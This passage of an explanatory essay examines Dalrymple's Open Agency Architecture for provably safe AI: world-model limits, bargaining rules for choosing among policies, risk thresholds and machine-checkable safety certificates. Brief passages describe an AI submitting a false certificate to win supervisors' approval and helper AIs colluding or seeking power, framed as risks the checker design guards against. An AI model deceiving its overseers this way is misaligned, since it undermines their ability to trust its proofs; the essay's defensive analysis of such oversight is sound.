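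The starting data would be just as hard to get. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and still needed manual correction. At the same resolution, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring a proof that DNA is safe for people amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

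In a comment on Kolly and Segerie's post, a researcher with years of experience in quantum chemistry raises the same difficulty for materials. Simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across takes days on hundreds of processor cores. The researcher worries that an AI might design a tiny machine that depends on a small effect the usual approximations leave out. Another commenter there describes the world model as more like a very coarse projection of the world than a simulation. A system using a coarse model could guard against the tiny machine by rejecting any design whose effects it can't bound, but it would then also reject new materials that might be harmless and valuable.

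The commenter who defended Dalrymple and colleagues against Dickson suggests asking only whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. Suppose the machine rejects any order that contains a stretch of 50 letters from a listed virus. Engineers could prove that it follows this rule without modelling the human body, because the rule is only about text. But the proof doesn't cover a new virus that isn't on the list, or someone who orders shorter pieces and joins them. A machine that prints only approved sequences would handle both cases if the approvals were sound, but it would be useless for most new research.

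Human minds pose the same problem. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead people, since a user might put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. A fixed script like the one the solar-panel robots use avoids the problem only by limiting what the AI can say, so nobody has to model what listeners will believe.

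A reply to a critic of Dalrymple and colleagues points out that the world model need not be built by hand, and that detecting whether an action causes harm may not be very hard once the model and a definition of harm exist. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough with the modelling before it is too late, because an AI with the abilities of a human expert would only add to the millions of hours that experts have already spent on these problems. Specula's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for software, but a model of an epidemic is harder to test because nobody can rerun the epidemic.

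Tegmark nevertheless argues in *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is for drugs. Drug regulators get such bounds from trials and don't require a proof from a model of the body. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular severe reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 patients. A very capable AI might behave differently after its trial ended, which is one reason Dalrymple wanted proofs.

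### The robot factory

The reviewer who rejected the comparison with the collider chose a less exotic test, a superhumanly efficient factory that makes robots. The reviewer finds it quite implausible that anyone could build and run such a factory under Dalrymple's plan and prove that it is safe, and also thinks that AI would have to manage something of this sort to be useful.

Bounds on speed and stopping time could cover part of the factory. Suppose a robot arm moves at no more than 2 metres a second and stops within half a second when someone crosses a light beam. It travels at most 1 metre before stopping. If people also approach at no more than 2 metres a second, we can prove, without modelling why they walked in, that a gap of 2 metres between the beam and the arm's reach is enough to prevent a collision.

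The harm from the factory's products is much harder to bound. A new robot might have a battery that catches fire after three years, or software that lets a stranger control it. Proving that the design is safe would require a model that includes the homes and workplaces where people will use the robot. The factory could be restricted to designs that people had already tested and approved, but this would give up much of the benefit of a superhuman designer.

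Dalrymple accepts a similar tradeoff for the solar-panel robots. In a 2024 comment, he says that people can probably specify such tasks without paralysing the AI, even if the tasks would not end the acute risk period. The reviewer's standard for usefulness seems too high for a single industry, since a controller that safely ran a grid's batteries could be very valuable without designing anything. The standard is more reasonable for OAA's original purpose, because an AI meant to protect the world from other AIs may well have to build things that nobody has tested before.

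## Choosing among policies by bargaining

Even in a well-modelled domain, more than one policy will usually satisfy the safety rules. Suppose an AI has found three ways to run a regional grid for the next five years, all with an acceptably small risk of a deadly blackout. One spends most of the maintenance budget on the city, one spends most of it on the surrounding countryside, and one splits it between them. No proof can settle which is best, because people in the city and the countryside want different things. OAA gives this choice to a bargaining solver and then lets the stakeholders vote on the result.

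The solver first calculates each stakeholder's expected utility for each policy. A utility is a number for how much a stakeholder values an outcome, and an expected utility is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The solver can also consider a *lottery*, which chooses among policies at random, for example one with 90% probability and another with 10%. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its policies' expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A bargaining rule then picks a policy or lottery that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off.

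If the result is a lottery, whoever controls the draw could cheat. Dalrymple therefore wants the random number to come from a source that anyone can verify, such as drand, a public service in which several organisations jointly generate numbers that none of them can predict or choose.

In a 2023 roadmap for a prototype, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, split the calculation into two stages. Software would list the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative sample of them, and then calculate the best probability for each. Dalrymple had already written code for two parties. The group hoped to extend it to more parties and try it on problems such as dividing research funds or a city's participatory budget.

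### Three ways to divide the gains

People have long known that combining preferences is difficult. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) begins its history with Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Bargaining rules avoid Arrow's theorem by also taking into account how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another and what each would get without an agreement.

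Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two parties' expected utilities from a policy or lottery, and let (*d*₁, *d*₂) be the disagreement point, the utilities they receive if they reach no agreement. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed choosing whatever maximises the product of the gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
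- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
- Changing the units or the zero point of one party's utilities makes no difference.
- Removing options that the rule didn't choose makes no difference, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) argues against it because an option that nobody chooses can still show how much a party is giving up.

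Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it. Let *b*₁ be the most the first party could get without pushing the second below its disagreement utility, and define *b*₂ in the same way. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂).

They replace independence with a form of monotonicity. If new options raise the most that one party can get at every level of the other's utility, the first party must not end up with less.

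The egalitarian rule equalises the gains, so that *u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extended this idea from two parties to groups of any size. They showed that, under some weak conditions, only rules of this family guarantee that no member of a group loses when the group's options expand. The drawback is that someone has to compare one party's utilities with another's.

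### The city and the countryside

Suppose the three grid policies have these utilities:

| Policy | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| City policy | 10 | 2 |
| Shared policy | 7 | 6 |
| Countryside policy | 2 | 9 |

If the parties can't agree, the old grid carries on, which is worth 2 to each of them.

The city policy gives gains of 8 and 0, so its Nash product is 0. The countryside policy also scores 0, and the shared policy scores 5 × 4 = 20. A lottery doesn't help. If the countryside policy gets probability *q* and the shared policy gets the rest, the product is

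(5 − 5*q*)(4 + 3*q*) = 20 − 5*q* − 15*q*²,

which falls as *q* rises. Mixing in the city policy also lowers the product, so Nash's rule picks the shared policy outright.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule equalises each side's gain as a fraction of its best possible gain, which is 8 for the city and 7 for the countryside. The shared policy gives the city 5/8 of its best gain and the countryside only 4/7, so the rule gives the countryside policy a small probability *q*. Solving (5 − 5*q*)/8 = (4 + 3*q*)/7 gives *q* = 3/59, or about 5%. The egalitarian rule equalises the gains themselves, so 5 − 5*q* = 4 + 3*q* and *q* is 12.5%.

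These differences are small, but the rules respond very differently when a party rescales its numbers. Suppose the countryside doubles all of its numbers, including the value of the old grid. Its preferences haven't changed, and the other two rules give the same answer as before. The egalitarian rule now gives the city policy a 27% chance, because the countryside's gains count as twice as large. Under this rule, a party could therefore do better by understating how much it cares. Turan and colleagues would show each person the options on a line from worst to best, which puts everyone on a similar scale. If the scale runs from the disagreement point to the best possible gain, the egalitarian rule becomes Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

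Nash's rule has a different weakness, which is that discovering a new policy can leave one party worse off. Suppose the AI discovers a policy worth 9 to the city and 5 to the countryside. The rule gives this policy a probability of 7/8 and the countryside policy 1/8, which lowers the countryside's expected utility from 6 to 5.5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would raise both parties' utilities slightly. This matters for OAA because its AI systems keep searching for better policies, and a stakeholder that expects to lose from a discovery has a reason to stop the search.

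Nash's rule is still a sensible default for stakeholders as different as a city and a farming region, since it doesn't require anyone to compare their utilities. It also extends easily to many parties, by maximising the product of their gains. Equalising gains among three or more parties can miss a change that would help one party without hurting the others, so the solver would need an extra step to make the result Pareto-optimal.

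### Better alternatives buy better deals

Now suppose the countryside installs solar panels and batteries, so that it would get 5 instead of 2 without an agreement. The three policies are worth the same as before, but the Nash product becomes

(5 − 5*q*)(1 + 3*q*) = 5 + 10*q* − 15*q*²,

which is largest at *q* = 1/3. The countryside policy goes from no chance to one chance in three, and all three rules move in the same direction:

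| Rule | Chance of the countryside policy, before → after | City's expected utility, before → after | Countryside's expected utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% → 33% | 7 → 5.33 | 6 → 7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5% → 38% | 6.75 → 5.09 | 6.15 → 7.15 |
| Egalitarian | 12.5% → 50% | 6.38 → 4.5 | 6.38 → 7.5 |

The disagreement point therefore matters much more here than the choice of rule. Every rule divides the gains from agreement, and a party that has less to gain needs a better offer. Somdeb Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, approves of this, saying it is intuitive that a party whose disagreement utility rises should get more. But it also gives parties a reason to spend money on alternatives they will never use. Under Nash's rule, the countryside would gain by buying the panels even if the agreement made them useless,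 as long as the purchase reduced its utility by less than 1 unit.

Using the status quo as the disagreement point favours whoever is already well off, even though it looks neutral. It also has to be a forecast, because the world will change while the parties negotiate. For advanced AI, the forecast may include an unrestrained race, in which case Dalrymple's coalition has to offer every member something better than racing. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie include, he says this depends on decision-makers believing that even the winner of the race would face a non-trivial chance of existential catastrophe. He was fairly optimistic that many already believed this.

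With the same numbers, the outcome depends heavily on that belief. Suppose the two parties are rival powers that value winning a race at 10 and losing it at 0, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, though they can't both be right. Each then expects 7 from racing, and no lottery over the three policies gives both of them that much, so they race. If each also believes there is a 30% chance that a catastrophe would wipe out the winner's prize, racing is worth only 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 to each, and both prefer the shared policy.

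Threats are a worse baseline. Suppose the countryside has solar panels, and the city threatens to cut the line between the two. If it did, the city would lose 1 unit of utility and the countryside 3, so the disagreement point moves from (2, 5) to (1, 2). Nash's rule then selects the shared policy again, and the city's utility rises from 5.33 to 7 even though it never cuts the line. Using threats as baselines would therefore reward stakeholders for preparing to hurt each other. The solver could instead set the baseline at what each party would do if no bargain were possible, but the parties would argue about what that is.

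Dalrymple's two-party code used another baseline, Random Dictator, in which each party has an equal chance of choosing whatever it likes. Each would choose its own policy, so the disagreement point is the average of the two, (6, 5.5). Nash's rule then gives the shared policy a probability of about 98%. The result no longer depends on threats or solar panels, but it does depend on which policies are proposed. If the city proposed a policy worth 10.1 to itself and −10 to the countryside, it would choose that one as dictator. The disagreement point would fall to (6.05, −0.5), and Nash's rule would give the original city policy a 65% chance, even though nobody would ever carry out the new proposal. The agenda-setting system or the safety rules would have to remove such proposals before they reached the solver.

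### Who bargains, and with how much weight

Somebody also has to decide who the parties are. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations and future people as candidates, but leave open how to represent them, weight them or measure their gains and losses. Dalrymple concedes that anyone who imposes OAA must say something substantive about who gets strong bargaining power, and suggests citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

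Nash's rule can include weights. Anbarci and Sun credit the general version to Harsanyi and Selten, who published it in 1972. It maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵃ(*u*₂ − *d*₂)ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are the parties' weights. When the old grid is worth 2 to both, doubling the countryside's weight gives its policy a probability of 2/9 and the countryside an expected utility of 6.67. To get the 7 that it got from its solar panels, the countryside would need two and a half times the city's weight. So a founding coalition could spend months negotiating equal weights and then undo them through its choice of disagreement point.

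The Nash product implicitly gives more weight to interests with more seats. Suppose the city's two boroughs join as separate stakeholders with identical utilities. The Nash product then counts the city's gain twice, so the city policy gets a probability of 1/9, which raises the city's utility to 7.33 and lowers the countryside's to 5.56. The other two rules ignore exact duplicates, which is an advantage when there is no agreement on who may split into how many delegations. But they give every distinct interest the same protection, however few people share it, and that is hard to defend too.

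*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder. Advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the technical knowledge to take part. The paper proposes that the weights vary from one decision to the next and be set democratically, perhaps by a council that experts advise. Someone would still have to choose the council, but weights set by a council answerable to voters would be easier to defend than weights picked by an AI developer. The paper also acknowledges that finding and empowering marginalised groups is institutional work that a formal framework can't do.

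Future people are harder to include in the bargaining. Nobody can ask them what they want, and there may be so many of them that equal weights would leave the living with almost no influence. The policy also affects which of them will exist, and a person who would never be born under the status quo has no obvious disagreement utility. A trustee could bargain for them, but the result would then depend on the trustee's guesses about what they want. For OAA's limited purpose, a safety rule that keeps humanity alive would protect future people more reliably than including them in the bargaining. The rule would not protect their interests in less serious matters, such as how much debt or radioactive waste they inherit.

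Some preferences perhaps shouldn't count, such as a stakeholder's wish for another's misfortune, but the solver would treat that wish like any other. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders will put humanity's survival first and that red-teaming will find and remove harmful desiderata, but they are uncertain how robust this is.

### Lies and honest disagreements

The examples so far assume that the parties report their utilities truthfully. Suppose the old grid is worth 2 to both, and the countryside says the shared policy is worth 5 to it when it is really worth 6. Nash's rule then gives the countryside policy a 1/8 chance, and the countryside's true expected utility rises from 6 to 6.375. The countryside would do better still by claiming it could get 5 without any agreement, because the solver would then treat it as if it had bought the solar panels. If both parties exaggerate, they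 may report disagreement utilities that no policy can beat and miss a deal that would have benefited both.

OAA's formal models could expose some of these lies. If rural residents claim to have a good alternative, the world model can include their batteries and show how long the batteries last, but it can't show how much the residents dislike blackouts.

Honest parties may also disagree about the facts. Dalrymple expects OAA to elicit different world models as well as different goals from stakeholders, and still to bargain over policies. This can go wrong if each party's expected utilities are calculated from its own beliefs. Suppose a policy gives the whole budget to the city after a mild autumn and to the countryside after a stormy one, and the party that gets the budget values the result at 10 while the other values it at 0. If the city is 90% sure of mild weather and the countryside is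 90% sure of storms, each expects 9. This policy would rank above sharing under every rule, but it is a bet, and the loser will be worse off than with the old grid.

One remedy is to require that a policy beat the disagreement point for every party under every stakeholder's model. The bet fails this requirement because, under the city's model, it is worth only 1 to the countryside, while the old grid is worth 2. But a stakeholder that has, or pretends to have, a very unusual model could block almost any policy.

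Credal sets complicate the lotteries too. Suppose the countryside can't put any probability on storms. One policy is worth 8 to it in a stormy year and 2 in a mild one, and another has these values reversed, so each is worth 2 in the worst case. A fair lottery between them has an expected value of 5 in either kind of year, provided that the weather doesn't depend on the draw, so a cautious party should prefer the lottery to either policy. The solver therefore can't value a lottery by averaging the policies' worst-case utilities, as it could with ordinary expected utilities. After the draw, though, the party faces a worst case of 2 again and may regret having agreed.

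### Acceptance instead of utilities

In October 2024, Dalrymple invited proposals for TA1.4, the sociotechnical part of the ARIA programme, with £3.4m for projects of up to 18 months. One of the open problems was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and tolerance for risk can't be reconciled. One suggestion was to search the Pareto frontier for the policy that a bargaining rule would choose, without training too many policies.

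Dalrymple's programme selected six teams. Five work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of advanced AI research organisations, privacy-preserving verification, and public deliberation about specifications. The work of the sixth, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), led by Markus Brill, is closest to the bargaining solver. In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, ASPAI member Jobst Heitzig (2024) had told other researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, that Dalrymple wanted to work with them.

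ASPAI's researchers have mostly asked stakeholders simpler questions instead of eliciting detailed utilities. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) assumes that each stakeholder has a private minimum standard and will say only whether a proposed lottery meets it. In one example with three options, no option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but they all accept a lottery that gives the options probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

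Their algorithm starts with one option that a stakeholder accepts and one that the stakeholder rejects, then queries the stakeholder about mixtures of the two until it finds the exact point where the answer changes. A few such points are enough to determine everything the stakeholder would accept. The algorithm then finds a lottery that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. If none exists, developers know to design better options instead of looking for a compromise. The method avoids comparing one person's utilities with another's. But Choo and colleagues deliberately leave out strategic answers, and a stakeholder who pretends to have a higher standard could get more, much as the countryside did by exaggerating its alternative.

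Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider what to do when no lottery satisfies everyone. In their example, a developer has two versions of a chatbot:

| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 15% |
| Permissive | 0.9% | 3% |

A safety team wants at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer wants at most 10% refusals. Neither version meets both limits alone, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious one does, with 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals. Then a regulator demands at most 0.3% harmful replies. No split can meet both this limit and the customer's, because the regulator's requires sending at least 75% of conversations to the cautious version and the customer's allows at most 58%.

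Teh and Goldberg measure how far a lottery is from the nearest point on each stakeholder's boundary between accepting and rejecting, and minimise an average of these distances, because counting rejections wouldn't distinguish small violations from large ones. The average can give extra weight to the largest violations. They also prove that accept-or-reject answers sometimes can't determine the distances, even with unlimited questions. Their most practical result for OAA may be that a random sample of stakeholders can give a good answer with high probability, and the number of questions needed doesn't grow with the population. This supports using citizens' panels, though Teh and Goldberg tested the method only on synthetic data.

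### Whether to bargain over safety at all

The chatbot example also shows the danger of compromising on a safety limit. If larger violations get extra weight, Teh and Goldberg's measure selects the point halfway between the customer's limit and the regulator's, so two-thirds of conversations go to the cautious version. There are then fewer refusals than there would be at the regulator's limit, but the rate of harmful replies is about 0.37%, which breaks that limit. That may be reasonable if a harmful reply means an insult, but not if it means instructions for making a virus. The method can also give stakeholders different weights, but any finite weight still allows some trade-off between their limits.

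OAA can avoid such trades by applying the safety specification before the solver starts, so that stakeholders bargain only over policies that have a valid proof. This protects people who have no part in the bargaining. If the city and the countryside would both gain from a policy that endangered a town across the border, the danger to the town would not count against the policy under any of the bargaining rules above.

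Each policy should also meet the limit separately. An average rate of harm is meaningful for a chatbot because it handles many conversations, but OAA might draw a single policy and run it for years. Suppose one policy carries no risk of a fatal accident and another carries a risk of 1 in 5,000. A fair lottery between them meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 before the draw, but afterwards people may have to live under a policy with twice the risk they agreed to.

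The stakeholders still have to agree on the limit. If three of them would accept risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, adopting the strictest limit may leave no useful policy. The average is about 1 in 2,700, which depends almost entirely on the highest of the three figures. The median is harder for any one stakeholder to manipulate, but two lax stakeholders can then outvote a cautious one whose population bears most of the risk.

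Dalrymple's call for proposals suggested asking society for a curve of tolerable risk rather than a single number. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use such curves to show how often they would tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number of people. For example, a curve might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of one or more deaths but only a 1 in 10 million chance of a thousand or more. This would correct ARIA's earlier example specification, which treated one death and the deaths of everyone in a city alike.

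*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026), another ASPAI paper, proposes a filter that could come between the safety proof and the solver. The filter selects the options a society should consider acceptable and leaves the final choice for later. An option can fail because too few people approve of it, because it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or because a clearly better one exists.

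To protect minorities, they give groups a veto. In the simplest version, a group with 20% of the voters can rule out the fifth of the options that it likes least, provided that every member disapproves of them. On its own, this lets through options that hardly anyone supports. Their preferred version therefore bases a group's power on its size relative to the number of people who approve of the option. This power is smallest when everyone outside the group approves, in which case a group of *s* out of *n* voters can block a fraction *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, or 25% for a fifth of the voters and 67% for two-fifths. No option survives if less than half the voters approve of it.

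Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets. One contained 319 votes in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those votes, accepting every answer that at least half the voters approved of let through an answer that a minority could have vetoed. In 52, the simplest veto rule let through an answer that fewer than half the voters approved of. The combined rule made neither mistake in any of the five datasets, as its design guarantees. However, Dong and colleagues assumed that people vote truthfully, and a minority that exaggerates its disapproval could block options it finds acceptable.

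Even an imperfect procedure would be a big change from current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it decides what risk is tolerable, having found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods are still underdeveloped for combining separate risks into one judgement about whether a system is acceptable.

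### The vote on the result

When the stakeholders vote on whether to deploy the solver's choice, they can reject a policy that scores well in the model but looks wrong to them. But the vote also puts pressure on the solver to choose policies that favor the majority, because a majority can vote for its own interests.

Suppose the city has 60% of the votes. If rejecting the shared policy only sends everyone back to the solver, the city can keep refusing until the countryside accepts something closer to the city policy. The bargaining rule then has little effect. Rejection needs a consequence the city wants to avoid, such as keeping the old grid for another year.

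A majority can also approve a policy that harms a minority. If the solver values the countryside's alternative at 2 when it is worth 6.5, it will propose the shared policy. That policy leaves the countryside worse off than no agreement would, but the city has enough votes to pass it. A minority veto like the one Dong and colleagues propose would help, as would requiring the solver and the voters to use the same baseline.

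The timing of the random draw also matters. Dalrymple's post puts the draw in the solver's step and the vote in the next, so the stakeholders might already know which policy was drawn when they vote. Under the egalitarian rule, the countryside policy has a one in eight chance. If it is drawn, the city gets 2, no more than from the old grid, so it has good reason to vote against the policy. If the city succeeds and the solver draws again, the countryside loses the small chance that made the lottery fair. The stakeholders could instead vote on the lottery before the draw, but then the city would have to honor the result if it lost.

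## Finding a policy and proving that it meets the specification

The bargaining solver can choose only among policies that have been found and proved safe. OAA gives both tasks to AI systems that may be far more capable than their human supervisors. Dalrymple's *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that such proofs will become practical soon enough that every member of a coalition large enough to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.

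### Training against the worst case

Suppose a policy is learning to run a power grid. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a simulator draws the weather and equipment faults at random, so the policy could train for a million simulated days without encountering a combination of events that makes it fail. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, a *verified simulator* instead searches for the worst events that the world model allows, such as a storm that cuts a line just as the battery runs low. The developers add these cases to the training data, the policy learns to handle them, and the search starts again.

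The simulator also gives a formal guarantee, for example that the worst possible shortfall is between 12 and 15 units. The lower figure comes from a run that the simulator has found, and the upper one from a proof that no run exceeds it. If the specification allows 16 units, the policy passes. If it allows only 10, the run that reached 12 goes back into training. If it allows 14, the simulator has to keep narrowing the range until the upper figure is at most 14 or the lower one is above 14.

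Dalrymple's 2024 thesis adds *probabilistic shielding*, in which the verifier rules out unacceptable actions during training so that the policy never tries them. The loop is still not guaranteed to end. Training on one bad case can create another, and a proof covering all cases may be infeasible even when the policy handles every case the search finds.

### Trusting the check but not the search

You can prove that 8,051 isn't a prime number by showing that it equals 83 × 97. Finding those factors takes some work, but checking them takes one multiplication, and the check is just as reliable whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a deceptive AI. In his thesis, Dalrymple calls a program a *certifying algorithm* if it supplies enough information with each answer for a much simpler program to check it. This checker must be easy enough to understand that people can formally verify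 it by hand.

OAA applies this idea to all the AI systems that help with checking. Their guidance may change how long a check takes, but never whether its answer is correct.

*Branch and bound* is a good example. Suppose a controller's output is *x* − *x*², where *x* is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and engineers must prove that the output never exceeds 0.3. A crude bound takes the largest *x* and the smallest *x*², which gives 1 − 0 = 1, too high to prove the limit. So the program splits the range and bounds each piece separately. Between 0 and 0.25, the output is at most 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, which proves the limit for that piece. Pieces near the middle need more splitting, but a width of 1/32 is always small enough, because the crude bound is then at most about 0.28.

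An AI can suggest which piece to split next and where. A bad suggestion wastes time, but no suggestion can make the program discard a piece whose bound is above 0.3. Good suggestions save a lot of time, which matters because the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of readings. Cutting each reading's range into 32 gives 32 pieces for one reading, 1,024 for two and about a billion for six.

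Dalrymple also uses this rule to answer worries about collusion. He argues that AI systems that only help a program compute tighter bounds have a poor channel for coordinating with each other or seeking power in the real world.

He was less sure in 2024 that strict proofs would be feasible, so his thesis also allows weaker evidence, such as a record of a randomised calculation. The checker confirms that the random numbers came from a public source and that the calculation followed its rules. But the method may guarantee only that the answer is probably about right, or that it would become right if the calculation ran for long enough. In the second case, the estimate could still be badly wrong when the operators have to decide.

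### A certificate for the grid

The earlier grid example shows how short a certificate can be. There, the shortfall *x* rises by one at each step with probability *p* between 0.2 and 1/3, and otherwise falls by one. Suppose the specification concerns the chance that a grid starting in balance ever reaches a shortfall of 10.

An AI proposes the function

*V*(*x*) = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰.

It is never negative, it equals 1 at a shortfall of 10, and it doubles with each unit of shortfall. Its expected value after one more step is

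*p* × 2ˣ⁻⁹ + (1 − *p*) × 2ˣ⁻¹¹ = *V*(*x*) × (1 + 3*p*)/2.

The last factor is 1 when *p* = 1/3 and less than 1 when *p* is smaller. So *V* never rises in expectation, whatever the shortfall and whichever of these values *p* takes at each step.

Now imagine freezing the grid as soon as the shortfall reaches 10. After any number of steps, the expected value of *V* is still no more than its starting value, *V*(0) = 2⁻¹⁰. Every run that has reached 10 contributes a value of 1 to this average, and no run contributes less than 0. The probability of having reached 10 therefore can't exceed the average:

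P(the shortfall ever reaches 10) ≤ 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

This covers unlimited time and every way *p* might vary within its range, which no number of simulations could do. The bound is as tight as possible, because the probability is exactly 1/1,024 when *p* is always 1/3. If *p* were 0.4, outside the agreed range, the probability would be about 1.7%.

Suppose the AI submits *V*(*x*) = 3ˣ⁻¹⁰ to win its supervisors' approval, since this function would give a bound of 1 in 59,049. At *p* = 1/3, the function's expected value rises by two-ninths at each step, so the checker rejects it. The check doesn't depend on how or why the AI came up with the function.

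If the stakeholders had set a limit of 1 in 10,000, the honest certificate would still be valid, but its bound would be too high. The policy could build up a surplus of four units before the guarantee begins. *V* would then start at 2⁻¹⁴, and the bound would fall to 1 in 16,384.

### Certificates that a network learns

*V* is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. Other certificates suit other kinds of guarantee. A *barrier function* separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The water tank's proof implicitly used one, the level minus 95 litres, which starts below zero and can never rise above it. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) reviews ways of training neural networks to serve as barrier functions, Lyapunov functions (which show that a system settles) or contraction metrics (which show that different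 runs of a system converge).

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced a version for systems that must reach a goal as well as avoid danger. Their function is at most 1 at the start and at least *λ* wherever the system is unsafe, and its expected value falls by a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches the goal. The system then reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/*λ*. Multiplying the grid's certificate by 1,024 puts it in nearly this form, with *λ* = 1,024. But at *p* = 1/3 its expected value doesn't fall, so it shows only that the grid avoids danger.

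In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), the same group tested the method on a simulated agent that had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching a wall while random noise pushed it around. With a single policy trained for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the attempt to verify the policy timed out. When the researchers divided the journey into short trips, they found three whose policies they could verify and join together.

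The proven success rates for individual trips were low, including 57.7% and 75.1%. These rates multiply when trips are joined, so a journey of three trips at 75% each would have a guaranteed success rate of only 42%. In the group's plots, the joined policies never entered an unsafe area, so they probably performed much better than the proven rates. But only proven performance counts in OAA, and these bounds are very far from a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

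Learned certificates have done better on computer hardware. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) consider requirements such as a circuit eventually answering every request. They train a network to compute a number that falls on each clock cycle while a request is waiting. The number can't fall forever, so a valid network proves that the wait must end.

They train the network on random runs of the circuit until it makes no errors on them, a stricter standard than most machine learning needs. An automated solver then checks every possible step, including those that never came up in training, and they add any counterexample to the training data. On 194 standard problems, for any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool. Alessandro Abate, who leads a verification group at Oxford, describes a similar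 combination for systems with random behaviour in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025). It trains on samples, then uses a solver with access to the full model.

In these methods, the solver does much more than multiply two factors. If the certificate is itself a neural network, someone has to show that it behaves correctly in every state, which is another neural-network verification problem. The solver is also a large program that could contain bugs. One remedy is to have it record its reasoning in a standard format that a small program can check. Dalrymple's thesis includes two such formats, Alethe and LFSC, among the kinds of evidence his certificate language should support.

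### How large a network the tools can handle

The best public measure of progress is an annual competition in which research groups' tools try to prove or refute statements about given networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent contest, held in Lisbon. The table gives examples of the problems set in the previous year's contest, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports. The tools didn't necessarily solve them all.

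| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to pixels don't change the label |
| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Small changes in demand don't push the settings far outside the grid's limits |
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | 5 | The advice has certain required properties |
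| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid throughout the range of states |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The drone settles from any state in a given region |

The largest network is the least relevant to OAA, because a proof that an image keeps its label concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple's thesis points out that such a property can't establish any kind of physical safety. The problems most similar to OAA's, which include how the surroundings respond, use networks with at most a few thousand parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are also hard to verify. For one benchmark, the proposers reduced them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

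The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast methods for bounding a network's output. In the main track, it proved 1,493 statements and refuted 1,082. Some of the other tools made mistakes, even though they lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained only 10 for a correct one. Under the strictest scoring, three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and five did when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences.

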